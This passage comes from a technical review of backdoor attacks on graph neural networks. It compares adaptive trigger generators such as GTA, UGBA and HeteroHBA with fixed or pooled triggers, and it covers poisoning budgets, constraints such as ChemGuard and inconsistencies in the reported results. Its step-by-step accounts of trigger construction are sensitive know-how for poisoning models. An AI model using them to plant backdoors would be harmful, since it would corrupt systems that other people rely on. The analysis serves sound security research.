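*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ChemGuard. Chemists often store a molecule as a string of text, from which software builds the graph. ChemGuard accepts a molecule only if the string describes a valid structure and the graph built from it matches the one submitted. The effective poisoning rate is the share of poisoned molecules that pass, so if an attacker poisons 100 molecules and 30 pass, it is 30%. ChemGuard can block an attack by removing poisoned molecules from the training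 data, and again later by rejecting the molecules the attacker wants misclassified. Nguyen and colleagues found that many graph attacks lost much of their success under this test.

ChemGuard does not rule out backdoors, however. ChemBack, an attack by the same researchers, attaches a small group of atoms to a molecule through a single bond, at an atom that can form one more bond. It discards invalid results and chooses a group that makes molecules resemble those of the target class. All its poisoned molecules pass ChemGuard, and its success rate stays high. It finds its triggers by search and needs no generator network or surrogate model. Passing ChemGuard shows that a molecule is formally valid, but a chemist might still be unable to make it.

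For a trigger to be realisable in a molecule, it must be a valid fragment and also be able to bond where it is attached. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns models that generate molecules, a single fluorine atom worked as a trigger 78% of the time. The researchers added it to the end of each molecule's list of atoms without checking whether it could bond there.

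### Feature limits in ABARC

ABARC, the attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, tries to keep its triggers realistic in graph classification by changing only the features of existing nodes.

1. The attacker picks a fixed share of the graph's nodes at random, 20% in the main experiments. In an average molecule of 16 atoms, this means four atoms.
2. For each feature $k$, the attacker gives all the chosen nodes the same new value, the graph's average plus an offset:

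$$\tilde{x}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q=1}^{M} x_{q,k} + \varphi$$

where $M$ is the number of nodes and $x_{q,k}$ is feature $k$ of node $q$.

3. The attacker makes the offset $\varphi$ as large as three limits allow. The graph's features before and after the change must have a cosine similarity above a threshold, no new value may exceed the largest in the graph, and a feature that takes only whole numbers must keep a whole number.

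The trigger is adaptive because the averages and limits come from the graph, but the method uses a formula and a greedy search instead of a trained generator.

In the paper's worked example, a trigger meets every limit but produces an implausible molecule. The attacker chooses two of the molecule's ten atoms and gives both an atomic number of 6, a valence of 1 and the coordinates (15.64, 9.03). The similarity is 0.703, just above the threshold of 0.7, and the other limits also hold. But the two atoms now occupy the same point, and their valence of 1 is unusual for carbon, which normally forms four bonds.

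The ABARC paper acknowledges that its limits ignore whether the valences of bonded atoms match, and that the attack cannot reach a high success rate if they must match. It suggests that defenders could filter the data for mismatches. ABARC's results on molecules therefore apply to edited graphs and, by the paper's account, would not carry over to valid molecules.

With access to 1% of each dataset, the attack succeeded between 96.4% and 100% of the time on those molecule, protein and fingerprint graphs, across three GNN architectures. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points. These experiments used a similarity threshold of only 0.5, which lets the combined feature vector rotate by almost 60 degrees. Raising the threshold reduced the success rate.

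The researchers changed features partly because changing edges worked poorly. A version of GTA that changed only edges succeeded 48% to 62% of the time on the AIDS molecules. In the Android study, changing only calls, without limits, worked 97.2% of the time, but the attacker also controlled the model's weights.

### Social and citation networks

In a social network, the attacker may control only a few accounts. Xi and colleagues also warn that the network's normal changes could undo fake relationships. Their attack on Facebook pages replaces a region of six existing pages, so a real attacker would have to control all six. Attaching new accounts through a single link, as in UGBA, seems more feasible.

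Binary features are another obstacle, because a generator can adjust a continuous feature gradually but can only switch a binary one on or off. GTA succeeded 89.7% of the time on Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% on Facebook pages, and Xi and colleagues suggest that Facebook's binary features explain the gap. The comparison can't establish this, because the target class holds 27% of the Bitcoin nodes but only 10% of the Facebook ones, so mistakes unrelated to the trigger would also land in the target class more often on Bitcoin.

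ABARC's version for node classification must also handle binary features, since each feature in a citation network may record whether a paper contains a certain word. The attacker uses GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which features matter most to a prediction, to select the top 30% of a node's features, then sets them all to a single value under the same kinds of limits as before. In the paper's example, the attacker selects three of a node's ten features, two of which are already 1. Setting the third to 1 gives a similarity of $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$.

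The settings do not scale to a real vocabulary such as Cora's, which has 1,433 word features, about 18 of which appear in a typical paper. Switching on 30% of the features would add more than 400 words and reduce the similarity to about 0.2, well below the study's threshold of 0.5. The experiments must have relaxed one of the limits or treated the features as continuous.

The attacker also deletes the target's edges to neighbours whose similarity to it is below 0.5, so that those neighbours don't dilute the trigger's effect. (The paper's text gives the condition as above 0.5, but its formula and example both use below.) A social media user can drop contacts, but an author can't easily remove a citation from a published paper.

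With these changes, ABARC succeeded 95.9% to 100% of the time on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.85 points. The attacker had access to 5% of the nodes, about 135 on Cora, where Dai and colleagues had poisoned ten. The experiments used benchmark graphs, and the researchers did not write papers or create accounts that would produce the altered features.

### Adding authors, papers and directors

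Many real networks contain several types of node, and an added node has to fit its type. *HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator for such graphs. It attacks paper nodes by adding author nodes in the ACM dataset, author nodes by adding paper nodes in DBLP, and film nodes by adding director nodes in IMDB.

A fake paper in DBLP needs links to conferences and subject terms as well as to the target author, because real papers have them. Gao and colleagues first collect the nodes that real papers connect to authors in the target class, and keep those that most affect a surrogate model's predictions. For each target, the generator scores these candidates using the target's features, the fake paper's features and random noise, then connects the fake paper to the highest-scoring ones. A penalty discourages the generator from choosing the same connections every time.

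The number of connections for each fake node comes from the real data. If 90% of directors have at most five films, each fake director gets five. This avoids conspicuous hubs, but every fake node has the same number of connections, at the high end of the normal range.

The generator computes the new node's features from the target's and rescales them to match real nodes of the same type:

$$\hat{x} = \sigma_{\text{real}}\,\frac{x - \mu_{\text{gen}}}{\sigma_{\text{gen}}} + \mu_{\text{real}}$$

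Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real or generated features. If the generated values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the real values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a generated value of 14 becomes 3. After training, a further linear layer brings the whole distribution closer to the real one. Neither step forces a binary feature to be 0 or 1.

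Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the nodes to be classified and tried each of the three classes in each dataset as the target, with three victim architectures. The attack success rate averaged 97.6% over the 27 combinations and was lowest, at 82.7%, for one class on IMDB. Removing outliers reduced the success rate to 68–73% on IMDB, but it stayed above 97% on DBLP.

The figures for clean accuracy are less reliable. The table implies that poisoning raised one IMDB model's accuracy by 24.7 points, but Gao and colleagues list the clean model's accuracy as 79.1%, which would put the backdoored model above 100%. They must have used a different clean model for that comparison.

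Some of the attack's success may also not depend on the backdoor. A fake paper that links an author to database conferences is ordinary evidence that the author works on databases, and a clean model might classify the author the same way. Gao and colleagues don't report how a clean model classifies the targets once the new nodes are attached.

A variant of the attack connects targets to existing nodes instead of adding new ones, so the attacker doesn't have to invent records. On ACM, it succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with two of the three architectures, but on IMDB its success rate ranged from 19% to 94%.

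Like ABARC, HeteroHBA has been tested only on benchmark graphs. A real attacker would have to add a false author, paper or director to a database that someone else maintains, and the record could still look wrong. The node and edge counts that Gao and colleagues give for IMDB match a widely used version in which every film has one director. In that version, an injected director would give the target film at least two, so a defender could find the targets by counting directors per film.

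## How much better do adaptive triggers perform than fixed ones?

Xi and colleagues compared adaptive triggers with optimised fixed triggers. Adaptation raised the attack success rate by up to 21 percentage points, though it made no difference in one setting. Later papers show gaps of more than 90 points, but they compare adaptive triggers with random ones, so those gaps also include the gain from optimising the trigger.

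### GTA against optimised fixed triggers

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with their two optimised fixed triggers. One is a complete subgraph with a single shared feature vector. The other is more flexible, with optimised edges and separate features for each node. Because all three attacks tamper with the model's weights and use the same settings, the difference in performance between the two fixed triggers shows what more thorough optimisation adds, and the difference between the flexible trigger and GTA shows what adaptation adds.

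| Task | Complete subgraph, shared features | Fixed, edges and features optimised | GTA | Gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 5.6 points |
| Toxicant to AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 points |
| AIDS to Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 14.3 points |
| Bitcoin | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 21.1 points |
| Facebook | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 9.5 points |

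The first three rows are graph classification tasks, in which the attacker had 1% of the data, and the last two are node classification tasks. Toxicant and AIDS are both collections of molecules, and "Toxicant to AIDS" means the model was pretrained on Toxicant and reused on AIDS.

GTA performed best on all five tasks. On Windows programs, Toxicant to AIDS and Facebook, however, the attacker gained more by moving from the simple fixed trigger to the flexible one than by moving from the flexible one to GTA's adaptive trigger.

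The smallest gain in the table, 2.5 points on AIDS, may be partly due to chance. Xi and colleagues put triggers into a quarter of the test graphs, which is about 300 graphs for AIDS, so the gain amounts to seven or eight molecules. They report one figure per setting and no spread between runs. The 14.3-point gain on Toxicant is much more reliable because it amounts to roughly 220 of about 1,550 graphs with triggers.

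Giving the attacker more data did not close the gap on Toxicant. With 5% of the data instead of 1%, the flexible fixed trigger improved only from 85.5% to 86.1%, while GTA reached 100%. On AIDS, the fixed trigger rose to 97.2% and GTA reached 100%. With a publicly available pretrained model, GTA led by 1.5 points on AIDS with 1% of the data, and both attacks reached 100% with 5%.

Success rates near 100% leave little room for improvement, so Xi and colleagues also measured how confident the model was in the target class when an attack succeeded. On both molecule tasks with 1% of the data, average confidence was 0.93 with the flexible fixed trigger and at least 0.99 with GTA's adaptive triggers.

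GTA lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points on the graph classification tasks in the table. On Facebook, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 and 4.0 for the fixed triggers.

Adaptation had a less consistent effect on how much the trigger disturbed the graph. One of the study's measures is algebraic connectivity, which is low when a graph is easy to split into two parts. On Toxicant, the complete subgraph changed it by 5.6%, the flexible fixed trigger by 1.2% and GTA by 1.1%, so nearly all of the improvement came from dropping the requirement that every pair of trigger nodes connect. On AIDS, the figures were 5.3%, 4.0% and 3.3%, so adaptation contributed more.

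### Larger triggers narrow the gap

Xi and colleagues varied the trigger from two to six nodes in graph classification. All three attacks succeeded more often with larger triggers, but the fixed ones gained most, while GTA already did well with small ones. An attacker using a fixed trigger can therefore make up part of the difference by adding a few nodes, though this changes the graph more and slightly lowers clean accuracy.

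In node classification, as trigger size increased from 3 to 15 nodes, success rates rose at first and then fell slightly. A suggested explanation is that the attack is meant to change every unlabelled node within the trigger's reach. A larger trigger has more influence but also reaches more nodes, and beyond some size the number of nodes to change grows faster than the influence.

The best trigger size also depends on how many features the attacker can edit. On Bitcoin, enlarging the trigger sometimes made GTA less successful when the attacker could change only 1% of each trigger node's features, but it helped when the attacker could change 50%. Raising the limit from 1% to 50% increased GTA's success rate by about 15%, which is comparable to the gain from adaptation on that dataset.

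GTA was also the least sensitive to the ratio of model updates to trigger updates during training, which Xi and colleagues varied from 1:8 to 8:1. Raising the ratio lowered the success of all three attacks, but GTA's fell least. This helps an attacker, who may not be able to test many settings. It also means that the main comparison could exaggerate GTA's lead, because all three attacks used the same default settings and a poor default would hurt the fixed triggers more.

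### The gap depends on the poisoning budget

Dai and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the number of poisoned nodes when attackers can only poison data. They used three-node triggers on OGB-arxiv, with GraphSAGE as the victim. They tested the poisoning version of GTA and the two random-trigger versions of SBA, SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen. All three attacks poison randomly chosen nodes.

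| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

GTA leads SBA-Gen by 44 points with 240 poisoned nodes and by 9 points with 2,400, so a reported lead means little without the poisoning budget. SBA-Gen's random triggers do work, but the victim model needs many more poisoned examples to learn them.

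The figures for the largest budget are uncertain because Dai and colleagues report the same experiment twice, with different results. The second time, as the baseline for their defence tests, SBA-Samp's success rate is 61.0% instead of 75.5%, and SBA-Gen's is 70.8% instead of 85.9%. GTA's is 94.8% both times. The paper describes the settings as the same and does not explain the difference, so GTA's lead over SBA-Gen is either 9 or 24 points.

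In the table's first set of figures, SBA-Gen needed 2,400 poisoned nodes to do slightly better than GTA did with 800. In the second, SBA-Gen did no better with 2,400 than GTA did with 400. GTA's learned triggers thus reduced the number of nodes the attacker had to poison by a factor of somewhere between three and six.

With 160 poisoned nodes, UGBA succeeded 91.0% of the time against GraphSAGE, while GTA needed between 800 and 2,400 to reach that rate. Adaptation can't explain this difference, because both attacks generate a trigger for each node.

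### Success rates without a defence

Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran all five attacks on four datasets with no defence in place. Each figure is an average over three victim architectures.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 33.8% | 34.4% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Flickr | 160 | 0% | 0% | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
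| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 36.0% | 43.4% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% |

The three generators perform similarly, and far better than the random triggers. Some of the random triggers' success on Pubmed may not be due to a backdoor, since a clean model could score around 20% there.

Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a wider spread on OGB-arxiv because they poisoned only 160 nodes. There, SBA-Samp succeeded 0.7% of the time and SBA-Gen 11.3%, compared with 75.0% for GTA and 96.6% for UGBA.

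GTA and UGBA are closer on the other graphs than their averages over architectures suggest. The table shows Dai and colleagues' results for each victim model on Cora and Flickr.

| Dataset and victim | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Cora, graph attention network | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| Flickr, GCN | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Flickr, GraphSAGE | 99.7% | 98.9% |
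| Flickr, graph attention network | 66.2% | 96.5% |

GTA matched or beat UGBA on Cora and Flickr except when the victim was a graph attention network. With that victim, GTA's results were very unstable, with standard deviations of 28 points on Cora and 35 on Flickr. UGBA's higher average on the two datasets therefore comes entirely from one architecture.

On Pubmed, the summary averages that Dai and colleagues report don't match their detailed results. The three detailed figures for GTA average 92.2%, but the summary lists 86.6%. Those for UGBA average 97.4%, but the summary lists 92.3%. Both summary figures are about five points lower, so the comparison between the attacks hardly changes.

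Interference between triggers in the same test graph may also distort these rates, and *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* lists the DPGBA study among those with this problem. This makes differences of two or three points between generators hard to trust, but interference is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap between a generator and a random trigger.

### What a comparison with SBA leaves out

SBA's trigger is random as well as fixed, so the lead of an adaptive trigger over it is the sum of two gains:

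$$S_{\text{adaptive}} - S_{\text{random}} = (S_{\text{optimised}} - S_{\text{random}}) + (S_{\text{adaptive}} - S_{\text{optimised}})$$

Here $S$ is the success rate, and "optimised" means the best single trigger the attacker can find and use everywhere. Only the second bracket is the gain from adaptation. Xi and colleagues measured only that bracket. Dai and colleagues measured only the total, as did Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

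The two sets of results suggest that optimisation accounts for most of GTA's lead over SBA-Gen. That lead is 46 to 89 points in the table of undefended results, whereas the largest gain from adaptation that Xi and colleagues found was 21 points. One figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other, because the attacker controls the model's weights in Xi and colleagues' setting but only poisons data in the table's. Still, adaptation would have to add at least twice as much in the poisoning setting to explain even the smallest gap.

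Liu and colleagues found that GTA and DPGBA each generate triggers with nearly identical features on Cora. This also suggests that adaptive triggers have only a small advantage, because if a generator produces almost the same trigger every time, a single optimised trigger could probably do nearly as well.

A simple, direct test would be to feed the generator the same constant vector for every node, so that it produces one trigger for all of them. The surrogate, losses and budget would stay the same, so any drop in attack success would measure what adaptation contributes. Neither UGBA's nor DPGBA's main comparison includes such a baseline.

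SBA is also hard to compare with the original GTA because, as Yang and colleagues note, the two attacks differ in how they train the model as well as in how they design the trigger. An attacker who sets the weights can make a model respond more strongly to almost any trigger, fixed or adaptive.

### Fixed triggers that almost always work

Some fixed triggers perform as well as any generator. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) attacks graph classifiers with random, unoptimised subgraphs. It generates one trigger for each of three target classes, using the same random-graph model as SBA. If the dataset has node features, each trigger node gets random values within the allowed range. The attacker connects a trigger to a random node of the graph with a single edge and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, whereas SBA rewires existing nodes.

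For comparison, Khan and colleagues used the same trigger settings in a version that replaces part of the graph. The table lists the lowest success rate among the three target classes.

| Dataset | Trigger added | Trigger replaces nodes | Accuracy lost, added | Accuracy lost, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 2.5% | 0.1 points | 72.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
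| ENZYMES | 89.0% | 14.0% | 3.3 points | 34.2 points |
| Reddit, 11 classes | 98.7% | 57.1% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Reddit, 5 classes | 96.4% | 37.4% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are image collections converted to graphs, in which each node is a small patch of an image. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 99.7% for four victim architectures. It was at least 99.0% even when the trigger was 2% of the average graph's size, or about two nodes.

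The low rates in the replacement column don't show that a single fixed trigger would fail, because each trigger has its own target class and the model also has to tell the triggers apart. On MNIST, the three success rates for replacement were 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1%, which add up to 102.5%. If the model couldn't distinguish the triggers at all, the rates would add up to at most 100%, because it could assign each graph to only one class. The model therefore barely distinguished the triggers in that experiment, and it had also lost most of its accuracy on clean graphs.

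The high rates for added triggers show that a graph backdoor doesn't need an adaptive or optimised trigger, but they don't show that *BadImplant* is better than GTA. Khan and colleagues did not run GTA, and their five datasets include none of the seven that Xi and colleagues used. *BadImplant*'s attacker also puts poisoned graphs directly into the victim's training set, whereas GTA's attacker in graph classification has no control over the user's later training, which the backdoor has to survive. By default, *BadImplant* poisons 5% of the graphs in every class except the target, or roughly 2,000 of CIFAR-10's 45,000 training graphs for each trigger. Even at a 1% poisoning rate, or about 400 graphs per trigger, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time.

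SBA succeeds less than 1% of the time on OGB-arxiv with 160 poisoned nodes, while the other attack succeeds almost every time, even though both use random subgraphs. The task, the budget and the trigger's features can evidently matter more than whether the trigger adapts.

An attacker can also improve a fixed trigger by choosing it carefully. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tested motifs, small patterns of connections that recur in real networks, as triggers on four graph classification datasets. Among the motifs with three or four nodes, those that rarely occur in the data tended to work better. The attack chooses a motif by counting how often each one appears, which takes no gradient descent and no generator. It then uses a shadow model, trained to imitate the victim, to find important nodes at which to place the trigger. The trigger's structure is therefore fixed,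 but its position depends on the graph.

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.73% in success rate over five baselines. The baselines include several kinds of attack, so the average doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain against the strongest one. The result does suggest that counting patterns in the dataset can capture part of what a generator learns about structure.

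For graphs with several types of node, *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* proposes a trigger that adds no new nodes. The attacker selects one existing node and connects each target to it through a chosen type of relationship, such as two papers sharing an author. The trigger does not depend on the target's features, which the paper says is why the attack remains stable when those features change. The paper also reports much higher success than earlier subgraph attacks at low budgets. The trigger is fixed, but unlike SBA's it is partly optimised, because the attacker chooses the node and the relationship carefully.

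### Choosing from a pool instead of generating

An attacker can prepare a limited set of triggers and choose from it, rather than using one trigger for everything or generating a new one for every node. *Attack by Yourself* (NeurIPS 2025) does this in an attack called EUMC. Its goal is harder than that of UGBA or DPGBA because the attacker wants to make the model assign the same node to any class by changing the attached trigger.

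1. The attacker samples hundreds of small subgraphs from the training graph.
2. The attacker attaches each one to a set of representative nodes and measures how a clean model's predicted probabilities change.
3. A subgraph that raises some class's probability by more than 0.2 on average becomes a candidate trigger for that class. The attacker keeps the strongest 40 per class.
4. The attacker optimises the triggers in this pool against a surrogate model, using the same kind of bilevel training as UGBA.
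5. To attack a node, the attacker picks the trigger for the desired class whose features are most similar to the node's. The attacker then connects the most similar trigger node to the target, along with any others above a similarity threshold.

The triggers start as real subgraphs but may not remain so after the fourth step. EUMC chooses each trigger and how to attach it based on the target node, so it isn't a fixed-trigger attack. It searches a list of triggers instead of using a generator.

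The success rates below are for attacks without a defence, averaged over all target classes and three victim architectures.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | EUMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 14.3% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 33.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 91.5% | 96.4% |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 33.3% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 80.1% | 90.6% |
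| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 25.0% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 14.3% | 93.1% | 24.6% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 2.5% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 68.8% | 83.8% |

SBA's rates are exactly one divided by the number of classes, as would be expected if the model's prediction doesn't depend on the attacker's target class. That would happen if SBA attaches the same trigger every time. These figures therefore don't measure how strong a random trigger is when the attacker has only one target class.

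The results for the generators also shouldn't be compared with those of Dai and colleagues. *Attack by Yourself* tested UGBA on Flickr with increasing numbers of target classes, and UGBA's success rate fell from 99.7% with one class to 98.1% with two, 65.5% with three and 24.7% with all seven. UGBA's poor result in the table comes from the harder task of targeting multiple classes, so EUMC's lead is little evidence that it would help an attacker who needs only one.

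The paper attributes this decline to generators, which it says are too small and simple to handle many classes. But GTA also uses generators, and on Flickr it succeeded 93.1% of the time with all seven classes, more often than EUMC. UGBA's similarity penalty or its choice of nodes may have caused the decline instead.

EUMC provides a second estimate of how much adaptation helps. In its ablation study on Flickr, the attack succeeded 89.4% of the time when the attacker chose triggers from the pool by similarity to the target, and 69.8% when the attacker chose them at random. Both versions use optimised triggers, and the difference of about 20 points is close to GTA's gain on Bitcoin. The estimate is noisy, because the standard deviation with random selection was 35.6 points. The random version is also still partly adaptive, because the attacker uses similarity to decide which trigger nodes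 to connect.

Replacing the real subgraphs' features with random starting values lowered the success rate more, to 61.5%, while starting from random edges lowered it only to 82.0%. For this attack, starting with good features mattered at least as much as matching the trigger to its target.

An attacker may not need many triggers to choose from. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) varied the number of prepared triggers from 20 to 100 on Cora and found almost no change in the success rate. Increasing the size of each trigger helped only up to five nodes. The experiment did not test fewer than 20 triggers, so it does not show how much the success rate would fall with only one.

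## Why does adapting the trigger help?

Xi and colleagues suggest two reasons why GTA's adaptive triggers outperform optimised fixed ones: the attacker has more options to search, and a trigger can fit the structure around it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who designed DPGBA, say that triggers in general work because victim models easily memorise unusual features and because message passing can let a trigger outweigh everything else near its target. Both effects would help a fixed trigger too, so they don't by themselves explain why an attacker should adapt one.

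### When is one trigger best for every node?

A simplified model, meant only as an illustration, helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a classifier gives a node with features $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, and assigns it to the target class if the score is positive. The attacker adds a trigger $g$ to the features, and the only limit is on its length. The new score is

$$w \cdot (x + g) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot g$$

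The trigger adds the same amount, $w \cdot g$, to every node's score, and this amount is largest when $g$ points in the same direction as $w$. If $w$ is (3, 4) and the trigger is limited to length 1, the best trigger is (0.6, 0.8), which raises every score by 5. That is enough to change the class of a node with a score of −4 but not one with a score of −6, and tailoring the trigger to each node would not change either result.

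Adaptation can help once there is a third class. Suppose the scores for classes A, B and the target are $x_1$, $-x_1$ and $x_2$, with a node from A at (1.2, 0) and a node from B at (−1.2, 0). Adding the trigger (−0.71, 0.71) to the A node gives scores of 0.49 for A, −0.49 for B and 0.71 for the target, so the attack succeeds. The mirror image, (0.71, 0.71), works for the B node. No single trigger $(g_1, g_2)$ of length 1 works for both nodes, because it would need $g_2 > 1.2 + g_1$ and $g_2 > 1.2 - g_1$, and therefore $g_2 > 1.2$, but a trigger of length 1 has $g_2 \le 1$.

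In this example the attacker needs one trigger per class, not one per node. This is consistent with *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, where 20 prepared triggers did about as well as 100 on Cora, which has seven classes. But differences between classes can't explain GTA's largest gain, which was on Bitcoin, because that dataset has only two classes.

With two classes, a nonlinear model can make different nodes need different triggers. Suppose each node has one feature and the score is $|x| - 2$, so the target class lies at both ends of the line. An attacker with a trigger of size 1.5 can push a node at 1 up to 2.5 and a node at −1 down to −2.5, and both change class. A single trigger of that size moves both nodes in the same direction, so only one changes class.

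Adaptation also helps when the trigger has to resemble the node it is attached to. Suppose the attacker needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the threshold that UGBA uses on OGB-arxiv. No single trigger can meet this threshold for two nodes with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best one is (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each. An adaptive attacker can use (0.8, 0.6) for the first node and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. For $n$ nodes whose features are all at right angles, the best single trigger reaches only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 for four nodes. This is the clearest case for adaptation, but it applies only when the attacker expects a defence that compares neighbours. DPGBA requires triggers to look ordinary for the whole graph, which would allow one trigger for every node.

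All these examples hold the model fixed, but a backdoor attacker also changes it. If every poisoned node carries the same pattern, training can create a direction that works for all nodes, even if the clean model had no such direction. Tailoring the trigger to each node should therefore matter less as the victim model learns more from the poisoned data.

### More options for the attacker

Xi and colleagues found that GTA was less sensitive to its training settings than the fixed triggers were, and they attribute this to a "larger optimization space". If a generator can imitate any fixed trigger by ignoring its input, then the best generator must do at least as well as the best fixed trigger on the attacker's own data:

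$$\min_\omega \sum_i L_i(\phi_\omega(G_i)) \ \leq\ \min_g \sum_i L_i(g)$$

Here $L_i$ is the attack loss on input $i$. UGBA's generator can imitate any fixed trigger if its MLP has bias terms, but GTA's can't imitate all of them. If GTA's $W_c$ and $W_f$ are both zero, every pair of trigger nodes passes the edge rule as printed and every node gets the same features, which reproduces the simpler of the two fixed baselines. GTA's generator can't in general reproduce the flexible baseline, because it computes each node's features from an encoding that changes with the graph. GTA still beat that baseline, but this wasn't guaranteed, because its search space doesn't include all of the baseline's triggers.

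A generator with more freedom can also overfit a small sample. Xi and colleagues suspect this is why GTA sometimes lowered clean accuracy slightly more than the flexible fixed trigger did. On Toxicant, with 1% of the data, GTA lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points, while the fixed trigger did not lower it. With 5%, neither lowered it measurably.

The success rates show no such problem. In attacks on Toxicant that started from a public pretrained encoder, GTA led the flexible fixed trigger by 13.7 points with 0.2% of the data (about 20 molecules), 10.4 points with 1%, and 5.1 points with 5%. The lead narrowed partly because GTA had reached 99.2% and had little room to improve. Still, if GTA did better only because it had more parameters to fit, its lead should not have been largest with so few examples.

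### Fitting the local structure

GTA's biggest gain in percentage points came in node classification. Xi and colleagues argue that this is because a network of thousands of nodes has a more complicated structure than a molecule, so matching the trigger to its surroundings matters more.

The table gives the share of the flexible fixed trigger's failures that GTA eliminated, not the gain in percentage points, because GTA can gain at most 5 points over a fixed trigger that already works 95% of the time. The shares come from the success rates with 1% of the data in graph classification and the full graph in node classification.

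| Task | Average nodes per graph | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicant to AIDS | 16 | 56% |
| AIDS to Toxicant | 19 | 99% |
| Windows programs | 606 | 100% |
| Bitcoin | 5,664 | 67% |
| Facebook | 12,539 | 24% |

By this measure, adaptation helped least on the largest graph, so the table doesn't support the idea that adapting helps more as graphs get larger. It also doesn't show that size reduces the benefit, because the node tasks are also harder for other reasons.

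Later generators weaken the structural explanation further. UGBA and DPGBA don't use the target's connections, so their triggers aren't adapting to the structure around it, yet both attacks usually succeed more than 90% of the time.

### Memorising unusual features

According to Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a victim model links outlying features to the target class more easily than ordinary features, and an unconstrained generator learns to produce them. Outlying features help the attack but are not essential, since DPGBA succeeds without them.

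*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) provides a theory that supports the claim about victim models, although it isn't specific to graphs. The theory covers an attacker who adds the same shift to every poisoned input and changes its label. A longer shift works better, and for a given length the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest.

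In one example, two classes are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and their points spread widely from left to right but little up and down. The poisoned model assigned triggered points to the target class most reliably when the trigger shifted them vertically, rather than along the line between the classes. Few clean points lie in the region that a vertical shift reaches, so the model can learn a separate rule for it without making mistakes elsewhere.

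In the extreme case, Wang and colleagues prove that if the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction is enough for a backdoor to work, given sufficient data and a suitable learning method. In a citation network, a word that no genuine paper contains would be such a direction. The attacker could add that word to every trigger, and the model could rely on it completely.

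But a single unused direction works equally well for every node. Memorisation therefore helps to explain why optimised triggers beat random ones, but not why adaptive triggers beat optimised fixed ones. It also fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that some generators give every trigger nearly the same features. The theory assumes that the poisoned share of the data stays constant as the dataset grows, which is a limitation for graphs. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when that share shrinks towards zero.

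Xi and colleagues offer a related explanation for why a backdoored GNN can stay accurate. They propose that an expressive GNN can "memorize" graphs with triggers without getting worse at classifying others. To test this, they varied the number of layers in a GCN pretrained on Toxicant and reused on AIDS.

| Layers | GTA's success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 93.9% |
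| 3 | 99.1% | 95.2% |

The attack succeeded more often on deeper models, but the increase was only about 11 of roughly 300 molecules. Extra layers also let information travel further through the graph, so the increase could come from this longer reach or from a greater capacity to memorise. Xi and colleagues ran the test only with GTA, so it doesn't show whether depth favours adaptive triggers over fixed ones.

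### How much of the success is a backdoor?

Triggers that fool an attacker's surrogate may also fool a clean model, in which case part of the reported success comes from evasion rather than the backdoor. Tailoring the trigger should help most against a clean model, because that model has not learned to respond to any particular trigger.

Finding out why adapting the trigger helps requires a second model, trained on the clean graph with the same architecture and settings as the victim. The researcher runs both models on the same test nodes, with and without the same generated triggers.

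Zhang and colleagues measured all four combinations for SBA's random triggers. The table gives the share of graphs from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

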